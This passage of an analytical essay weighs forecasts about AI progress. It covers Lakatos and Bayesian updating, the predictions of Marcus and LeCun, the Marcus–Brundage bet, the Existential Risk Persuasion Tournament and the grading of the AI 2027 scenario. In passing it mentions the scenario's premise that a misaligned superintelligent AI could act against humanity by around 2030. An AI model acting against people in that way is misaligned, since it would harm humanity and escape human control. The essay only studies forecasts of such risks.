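People also disagree about what to conclude from the lack of strong evidence so far. When a reviewer found the book unconvincing, one of its defenders argued that lack of proof is a fact about a list of arguments, not about the world. The defender thought the reviewer should say instead that the idea seemed unlikely to begin with, because missing evidence counts against a theory only if the theory predicted that we would have it. The defender welcomed criticism of any argument for doom that had predicted openly sociopathic behaviour from every model the size of Claude.

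A critic answered that when the leading experts write a whole book and still fail to convince, the failure is evidence against their theory. Suppose a reader thinks the theory has a 20% chance of being true. The reader also thinks that even its best advocates would have a 70% chance of lacking a convincing case so far if it is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. An unconvincing book then lowers the 20% to about 16%. If both chances were 95%, the book would change nothing. The defender is assuming something close to this, and noted that MIRI expects agreement about superintelligence to be hard to reach before superintelligence arrives. That may be right, but it also means that readers who start out doubtful have been given little reason to change their minds.

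Barnett and colleagues claim that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. Evidence from later models could support or undermine this claim, so the optimists have made the kind of testable claim they ask MIRI to make. But they do not say how badly a later model would have to behave, or how many patches would have to fail, before they stopped expecting trial and correction to work.

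## Protecting a core claim: predictions that deep learning would stall

Barnett and colleagues accused MIRI of explaining events only after they happened. People who doubt that AI will soon be powerful can do that too, and two of the best known have been making predictions for long enough that we can check them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since 2001 that neural networks need to be supplemented with symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols by fixed rules, as in algebra and ordinary software. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. He thinks neural networks will be enough, but not networks that learn mainly by predicting text.

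The two agree that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, but disagree about what is missing. Their agreement bears on AI risk because someone who expects the present approach to stall has less reason to fear that a very powerful machine will arrive soon.

### Lakatos on failed predictions

Popper wanted scientists to say what would refute their theories. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, argued in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, that one failed prediction hardly ever refutes anything. In his example, a physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate a planet's path, and the planet strays from it. The physicist keeps Newton's laws, supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one, and calculates where it must be. When no telescope finds it, he decides that it is too small to see and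 asks for a bigger telescope. When that fails too, he supposes that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and so on.

Lakatos called Newton's laws in this story the "hard core", or core claim, of a research programme. Around them is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that no other planet is nearby. When a prediction fails, scientists may blame one of these assumptions and spare the core. Lakatos thought this was often good science, but he wanted the revision to be *progressive*, meaning that it predicts new facts that people would not otherwise have expected, and at least some of those predictions come true. A revision that only accounts for the failed prediction is *degenerating*.

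Astronomers have tried the same revision twice, with different results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of where he had told them to look. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit in 1915.

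Lakatos thought scientists need not abandon a degenerating programme at once, because some recover. He later wrote that a person may rationally stay with one but must not deny its poor public record. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme. He was right, but an observer can still use the standard to decide how much credit a revision deserves.

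### What Marcus predicted

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he said he had anticipated in 2012. His best-known statement of this view is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in the magazine *Nautilus*. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had published "scaling laws" showing that language models improved steadily as they grew and learned from more data. Marcus replied that these laws described how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding. He added that they were only observed regularities and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He then wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", citing research in which making models larger had started to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

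Marcus had some striking evidence. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone with a cold who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued with "drink it. You are now dead." In December 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 in a contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. He concluded that the best way forward was a hybrid of neural networks and symbols, often called neurosymbolic AI.

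Marcus now thinks that people misremember the essay. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, he said it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", and he made the same complaint on X. That is a fair description of much of the essay, which spends many pages on the case for hybrids. But he had also suggested that the limits might already have arrived, and the title is in the present tense. That suggestion has held up badly, since GPT-4 came out a year later and the models of 2026 are far better than GPT-3 at reasoning and common sense. Part of the improvement came from human feedback and reinforcement learning rather than size, so a defender can still say that *pure* scaling was running out. Marcus had also hedged with "may" and "perhaps", and gave no date.

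His lists of errors were easier to check. Benjamin Todd went through several in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025). In January 2020 Marcus published simple problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and called them "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In early 2025 he found ChatGPT making mistakes in a table of American states, but he was using the free version. Todd put the same questions to o1, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering, and it made none of the mistakes Marcus had spotted, so in this case Marcus had misjudged what AI could already do.

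The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar complaint about the earlier lists. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) quotes Marcus's reply that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that there was no reason to think "the underlying problem" had gone away. In Lakatos's terms, the claim about an underlying problem is the core and the lists belong to the protective belt, so Marcus could give up each list without giving up the core.

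He has also published predictions with dates, and he reviews them more often than most commentators do.

| Made | Prediction | Outcome | What Marcus said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still invent facts and make foolish, unpredictable errors | Held | He had been "right on the money" |
| December 2022 | Nobody will be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other software | Developers soon connected it, with some errors | The whole list "largely held true" for the models of 2024 |
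| December 2022 | Within a decade, the field will turn from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques | Well under way by 2026 | The success of hybrids is "complete vindication" |
| Before 2024 | People will see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment | Mostly failed | "Overstated but not entirely off the mark" |
| End of 2024 | No AGI in 2025, and no system will do more than four of ten hard tasks | Held, by his own count on the tasks | One of 16 successes out of 17, on each point |
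| End of 2024 | Valuations of the major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025 | They rose | 2025 will be remembered as the peak of the bubble |

The first three rows come from *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, which Marcus posted on Christmas Day 2022. He later reused the list for GPT-5 in *What to expect when you're expecting*, changing the model's name and trimming a few lines. Reusing it was a fair way to show that he stood by it. But "hallucinations will still be common" can be true of two models even if the second makes a tenth as many errors, so the list can't measure the progress his critics point to.

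In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he sorted his forecasts by high, medium and low confidence. He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, because it then raised money at a valuation above $150 billion. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. If "high confidence" meant about 90%, he should have expected about 15, so this is a good result.

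Marcus's record on the seventeen predictions shows less about who is right on AI, because nine of them predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits over AI or hallucinations. Nearly everybody who disagrees with him expected the lawsuits too, so their arrival has a likelihood ratio of about 1. His prediction that there would be no AGI in 2025 was a better test, since Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of that year. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by a writer called davegoldblatt, reports on 2,218 testable claims extracted from Marcus's newsletter. Its finding that he is more right than wrong is a fair answer to people who say he is always wrong, but a count of correct claims doesn't show how many of them his opponents would also have made.

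Marcus ended his predictions for 2026 by saying that he expected to be less accurate than the year before, because the field had become more open to ideas other than language models, and that genuine progress would come from this openness. He deserves some credit for saying so in advance. But he can still count his successful forecasts as support, and he can explain any failures by saying that the field has started to take his advice.

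### What LeCun predicted

LeCun's most famous prediction is unusually clear. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, everybody knows the object will move too. He thought no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Just over a year later, GPT-4 answered such questions correctly.

Someone can keep a core claim by giving up an auxiliary hypothesis. LeCun's core claim is that a machine needs a model of the physical world, which it has to learn mostly from something richer than text. His auxiliary hypothesis was that text doesn't contain everyday facts about objects. Text evidently contains many of them, at least indirectly, but someone can accept this and still think that text can't teach a robot to clear the table. However, LeCun had said "never", which left very little room for doubt about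 the auxiliary hypothesis.

In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that models of this kind could not be fixed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. In 2025 an OpenAI model produced long olympiad proofs without tools, which would have been nearly impossible if the argument held at any ordinary error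 rate.

By 2024 he was relying more on a comparison of data. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, while the largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, one-fiftieth as much. This may be a good reason to think that machines should learn from video, but it doesn't show which tasks text-trained models will fail at, so it is much harder to refute than the example of the table.

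At Davos in January 2025, he made another dated prediction, that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system. They are still central in 2026, but the five years don't end until January 2030. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. In September 2026, the French business magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

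LeCun's programme has a positive result of the kind Lakatos wanted. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is some support for learning from video, but little evidence that language models will stall, since both approaches could work.

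### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus's most specific commitment about the near future is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. The bet grew out of a challenge to Musk, who had said he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus invited him to back this with money in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk didn't accept, but Brundage later agreed to a version of the bet, and he and Marcus published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024.

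Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
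5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by someone who is not an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, likewise.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, likewise.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

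A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Using ten separate systems doesn't count, though developers may adapt one system to a task. The two men later narrowed the tenth task to papers that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, and required 20 successes out of 20.

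Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks if AI falls short, and Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks if it succeeds. Both promised to donate their own amounts in either case, so they are betting on who chooses the charities. Brundage should accept only if he thinks success is more than about 91% likely. Marcus should accept if he thinks it is less likely than that, so he could have accepted while believing that AI would probably do eight of the tasks. The two added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

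The bet therefore tests Brundage severely and Marcus only mildly. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. The forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed milestones before 2030.

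The outcome is still open, and only the judges can settle it. In December 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and maybe none, but he was judging his own bet. AI has since become much stronger at programming and mathematics, the subjects of two of the tasks, so his count may well be too low by now.

Either result would be weak evidence about Marcus's core claim. Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, and three of them require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Marcus would therefore win even if AI did the other seven, which would have astonished most readers of the 2022 essay. The terms also allow any kind of AI, so if a language model with symbolic tools did all ten tasks, Marcus would lose $2,000 but could still say that he had always recommended hybrids.

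### How much blame an auxiliary can take

Lakatos didn't quantify how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a core claim, but we can calculate it with Bayes' rule. The philosopher Jon Dorling did this in a 1979 paper, *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem*. (Duhem's problem is how to decide which of several assumptions a failed prediction counts against.) One of his examples was a nineteenth-century discrepancy in the motion of the Moon. He supposed that an astronomer of the time was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that the tides were too weak to matter. With plausible values for the other probabilities, the discrepancy reduced confidence in Newton's theory to just under 90% and confidence in the assumption about tides to about 0.3%. So a failed prediction can leave confidence in a core claim almost unchanged,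 and someone who says so isn't necessarily making excuses.

In an example closer to Marcus's case, someone gives 80% to the core claim that general intelligence needs more than a scaled-up language model. They give 50% to the auxiliary claim that a model without the missing ingredient will keep failing at a certain list of reasoning problems, and they treat the two claims as independent. Then a larger model solves the problems. Suppose the probability of this was 5% if both claims are true and 50% otherwise.

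| Core | Auxiliary | Probability before | Probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| True | False | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| False | True | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| False | False | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The products add up to 32%. The core is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 22/32, or 69%. The auxiliary is true in the first and third rows, so its new probability is 7/32, or 22%. This person is right to put most of the blame on the auxiliary, because they had doubted it all along.

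If the person had started with 90% credence in the auxiliary, the same observation would have lowered their credence in the core claim to 43% and in the auxiliary to 72%. So they can legitimately blame the auxiliary only to the extent that they doubted it beforehand. Afterwards they can easily say they never put much weight on those particular problems, and nobody can check this unless their earlier credence is on record.

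Marcus published no such credence, but he did treat GPT-2's failures on the problems as evidence for his core claim. Under the same assumptions, a failure by the larger model would have raised credence in the core claim from 80% to 85% if the auxiliary was at 50%, and to 88% if it was at 90%. Someone who accepts the larger rise when the model fails also has to accept the larger fall when it succeeds, to 43% rather than 69%.

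Each time the person replaces a failed auxiliary, their confidence in the core claim should also fall, and these drops add up. Suppose the person draws up a new list after each defeat, gives each new auxiliary 50%, and the next model solves that list too. Confidence in the core should fall from 80% to 69%, then to 55%, then to 40%. Each replacement is reasonable on its own, but a person who is still 80% confident after three of them has ignored evidence. These figures assume that the lists are independent tests, so they overstate the drop if the lists mostly repeat one another.

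Michael Strevens gave a more general treatment in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). He isolated the part of an observation's effect that comes only from refuting the combination of core and auxiliary. When the two are independent, the core's new probability is

P(core) × (1 − P(auxiliary)) / (1 − P(core) × P(auxiliary))

With 80% and 50% this gives 67%, close to the 69% above, where the observation was unlikely but not impossible. Under the formula, the surer one was of the auxiliary, the further the probability of the core falls.

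Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the idealisation behind this is far stronger than it looks, because an observation usually does more than refute the combination. This matters here because the table gives the model's success a probability of 50% if the core is false, but people who believed in scaling would have said something like 90%. With that change, the core's probability falls to 55% instead of 69%. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, had a more basic complaint about Dorling's method. Since the probabilities are personal, almost anyone can find a set that protects their favourite theory. This is a strong objection to reconstructing somebody's credences afterwards, but it is much weaker if they wrote them down first.

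The figure in the second row, which connects this to Lakatos, is how strongly the core and whatever replaces the auxiliary together predicted the success. At 50%, the replacement favors neither success nor failure. If the figure had been 90%, and everything else in the table had stayed the same, confidence in the core would have fallen only from 80% to 79%. A revision that would have led people to expect the new fact therefore barely lowers confidence in the core.

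### Claude Code and the claim of vindication

Marcus says he has a revision like that. Claude Code is an Anthropic program in which a language model reads, writes and runs software. In April 2026, Marcus called it the biggest advance in AI since the LLM, in a piece with that title (*The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*), and credited its success to classical symbolic AI. He wrote that at its centre is a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested up to twelve levels deep. He concluded that "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling". In May he wrote on X that its success was "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

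He deserves some credit. In his 2018 paper, he called deep learning one tool among many and did not ask anyone to abandon it. In December 2022, when many people expected scale to be enough, he made a dated prediction about combining language models with other techniques. Most leading systems now include search tools, code execution and automatic checkers, so his programme's prediction on that point came true.

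The claim of "vindication for everything" is harder to defend. Marcus counts any model that calls a piece of code as neurosymbolic, a definition so wide that nearly every useful AI product would support him. Critics accused him of retreating from the bold claim that language models are the wrong approach to the modest one that they work better with a code interpreter. The olympiad result is also awkward for him. In 2022 he wrote that symbols were much better placed than neural networks to reason through complex scenarios, and that deep learning still struggled even with arithmetic, but three years later a language model wrote gold-medal proofs without tools.

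His explanation of Claude Code can be tested, though. If the rules account for most of the gain, an older model should do nearly as well inside the same program. The SWE-bench team, which maintains a collection of real software bugs, has run many models inside one simple agent program of about a hundred lines. In 2025, GPT-4o fixed about a fifth of the bugs there and Claude Opus 4 about two thirds. The benchmark has known faults, and Claude Code is a different program, but a difference that large must come mainly from the models. Marcus could answer that developers train newer models with symbolic checkers, such as software that tests whether code runs. That may be true, but it would attribute the gain to training instead of the 486 branch points, and he would need a new prediction to support it.

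Marcus has used the same explanation against results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task an AI can complete with 50% success, based on the time a human would need. That length has grown very fast. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an automated summary of his May 2026 post, he argued that 50% is a low bar and that the gains may come from symbolic tools. The first point is fair, since few people would hire someone who fails half the time. But METR also publishes the length for 80% success, which is shorter and has grown at a similar rate, so his objection to the 50% bar affects the level but not the trend.

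The same standard applies to MIRI's revisions. Its researchers dropped the expectation that a small team would build the decisive AI, and they were surprised at how early AI mastered language, but they kept their core claim about superintelligence. Who builds the AI has little to do with what it would do, so the first failure damages Yudkowsky's standing as a forecaster far more than it damages the core claim. The surprise about language is closer to the core, as Barnett argued. In both cases MIRI mostly adjusted its theory to fit the failure, and did not use the revised theory to make a dated prediction that its opponents would have rejected. By Lakatos's standard those revisions are degenerating, as is LeCun's retreat from the table example to the argument about the quantity of data.

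### Chess and the argument from asymmetry

Sceptics have a general reason for not being moved by each new success. One argued on an effective altruism forum that if computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI. But computers could play competently by the 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, and this was not strong evidence that AGI was imminent. Marcus similarly writes in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks "does not entail general intelligence".

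Conservation of expected evidence allows this argument, even though it can look like a way of counting only bad news. Suppose someone gives imminent AGI a 20% chance, and thinks a computer has a 99% chance of playing good chess if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it isn't. Success multiplies the odds of imminent AGI by 1.1, which raises the 20% to about 22%. Failure divides the odds by 10, which lowers it to about 2%. The expected credence stays at 20% because the large drop is much less likely than the small rise.

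The asymmetry depends on the person having expected the success. We can see this by keeping the 20% and the claim that failure would lower it to 2%, while varying how likely the person thought success was.

| Chance of success, stated beforehand | Credence in imminent AGI after success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 20% | 92% |

A sceptic who says that AI is very unlikely to manage some task soon, and that its failure is strong evidence against AGI, can't dismiss a success as unimportant. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue was a large surprise for anyone who firmly held that view. The right response was to drop the assumption that chess requires general intelligence, because anybody could see that Deep Blue won by searching through enormous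 numbers of positions. Language models are harder to inspect, so a sceptic who says that one of them has also found a shortcut needs other evidence, such as failures on problems slightly different from those in its training data.

A benchmark result can be evidence of general intelligence, though Marcus is right that no benchmark entails it. In their bet, he and Brundage agreed in writing that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus did not say how likely he thought such success was. If he gave it a 10% chance and AI does eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, his credence in AGI could rise as much as tenfold under Bayes' rule. If he gave it 60%, his credence could rise by at most two thirds.

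## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and AI 2027: forecasts scored afterwards

Marcus published no probability for the outcome of his bet with Brundage. In 2022, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities for what AI would be able to do over the next few years and for whether it would wipe out humanity. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and as a group they saw little danger. Three years later, the organisers checked the forecasts that had come due.

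A group that sees a great deal of danger from AI published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025 and has since graded it twice. AI improved faster than the superforecasters expected but more slowly than the scenario predicted.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters took part, along with 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI asked 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI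 released ChatGPT.

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. The experts would bring knowledge, the superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and teams competing for money would converge on good estimates. But Longterm Wiki reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and that the debate brought the two groups hardly any closer.

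The disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts doesn't yet show that either group ignored evidence, because each could have a reason not to treat the other as a peer. A superforecaster might reasonably discount the experts' views because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it, and an expert might reasonably think that a good record on elections and oil prices is a poor guide to how accurate someone will be about a new technology.

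The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, but they would be very hard to score. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, the superforecasters will have outscored the experts by log₂(99.62/97), or about 0.04 bit. If it has, the experts will have outscored the superforecasters by 3 bits, but no one will be alive to score the forecasts. FRI therefore wanted to know whether accuracy on questions that resolve sooner could show whose long-range estimates deserve more trust.

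### What both groups missed

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

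| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

Both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance. The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. The experts' forecast for olympiad gold was close to Christiano's 8%, although he had published his figure eight months before the tournament closed. Yudkowsky's 16% would have scored 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters' forecast on that question.

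The experts' leads add up to 6 bits. If the four results were independent, an onlooker who trusted both groups equally beforehand would now trust the experts about 65 times as much on questions like these. But the results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who failed to foresee that was likely to forecast all four badly. If the four count as a single test, the experts' lead is closer to the average of 1.5 bits, or a factor of 2.8.

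The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

The experts expected more of both AI and hydrogen technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Their better score on AI may therefore be due partly to greater knowledge of AI and partly to a general optimism about technology among people who work on it.

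Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. All the groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

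The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A person can earn a very good record on such questions by expecting little to happen, but that record doesn't show how well they would forecast when a great deal happens. The no-change rule gives extinction a probability of zero, and it will score perfectly whenever that question is scored, because nobody could score it after an extinction.

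### Whether accurate forecasters worried more

FRI also divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no pattern when it compared the quarters' views on long-term risk. The correlation between accuracy and risk estimates was close to zero for AI and for every other risk. FRI concluded that short-range accuracy has so far provided only limited evidence about whose views on risk are most credible.

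That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. A few dozen questions give a noisy measure of one person's skill, and noise makes any real correlation look smaller. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, and someone who predicts the price of hydrogen well may have no insight into AI. Still, neither side can use these results to claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

Suppose an onlooker disregards all this and gives the experts' extinction forecasts all the extra weight that their lead on benchmarks would earn them. If the onlooker trusted both groups equally at first, the average of their estimates was 1.7%. Weighting the experts 2.8 times as heavily raises it to 2.3%, and weighting them 65 times as heavily raises it to just under 3%. No weighting can raise it above the experts' own estimate of 3%, and MIRI considers the risk higher than either group did.

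A superforecaster can also admit to having been wrong about AI progress and still have good reason to stay well below the experts' estimate. To use invented figures, the 0.38% might be a 38% chance that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity arrives by 2100, multiplied by a 1% chance that it then kills everyone. If the benchmark results persuaded this person that such AI is certain to arrive by then, their estimate should rise to 1%. To go higher, they would need to raise the chance that such AI kills everyone, and the olympiad result gives them little reason to do that.

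An accuser also can't use the size of the surprise to work out how far someone should have moved. By conservation of expected evidence, an event that a person gave a 2.3% chance can multiply their credence in something else by up to 43. A superforecaster who gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance could therefore have consistently moved to about 16% after Olympiad gold, or stayed at 0.38%. The right response depends on how likely they thought gold would be if AI later caused extinction, and nobody can recover that from separate forecasts of the two events.

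FRI wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. The charge of failing to update is stronger against experts who underestimate progress year after year than against those who have done so once, but an accuser would have to show that the same individuals were wrong each time. The charge would also be about their forecasts of AI progress, not their forecasts of risk.

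The next large set of answers is due in 2030, when FRI hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at about 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters, and if he doesn't, they will lose about an eighth of a bit to them.

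### What AI 2027 claimed

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027 for their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and Alexander volunteered to make it more readable, according to the project's *About Us* page. AI 2027 is a story, with figures, about the next few years. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence by early 2028. If the AI is misaligned, it could act against people as early as 2030.

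The authors did not think the scenario was the most likely course of events in every respect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, or most likely year, for the intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and the rest of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly four in five possible futures would be slower.

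The authors therefore expected events to happen later than in their story, so a delay does not refute them. But the story gives values and dates without a probability for each, so it cannot be scored in bits as FRI's forecasts can. The authors instead scored the story's pace against actual events.

### How the authors arrived at 65%

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. For each figure, the graders estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

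| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025, at OpenAI |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

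The delay in OpenAI's valuation can be converted into a rough pace. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April. In the scenario it reached $500 billion about two months later, but the actual rise took about six months, so by this measure events moved at about a third of the predicted speed.

The graders' 15 numerical predictions gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven were about computing power, which the graders considered less informative because they were mostly unsure what AI would be able to do with a given amount of it. They therefore combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories. They had a sensible reason for using this method, but it lowered the result to between 58% and 66%, which they reported as roughly 65%.

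The graders then recalculated the scenario's dates at 65% of its pace. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, the first step would take 32 months, until December 2027, and the second would take 51, until mid-2029. The graders also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and allowing for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

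The graders also judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace. Some were safe predictions. For example, the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out, and the graders called it an easy prediction.

### From 65% to 75%

The team graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Using 75%, the team expected an "Automated Coder" in mid-2027. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

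Dividing the scenario's 21 and 33 months by the pace gives these dates:

| Pace | AI takes over programming | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 25% | April 2032 | April 2036 |

Part of the rise from 65% to 75% came from a change in what the team counted. It dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where the scenario had been badly wrong, and those about computing power in late 2025. It also split its single estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into one for public models and one for companies' internal models.

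This makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, because a test score from the summer of 2025 is out of date. But any misses from 2025 still count when judging how well Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast. The team did not design the 75% figure to grade the scenario's accuracy.

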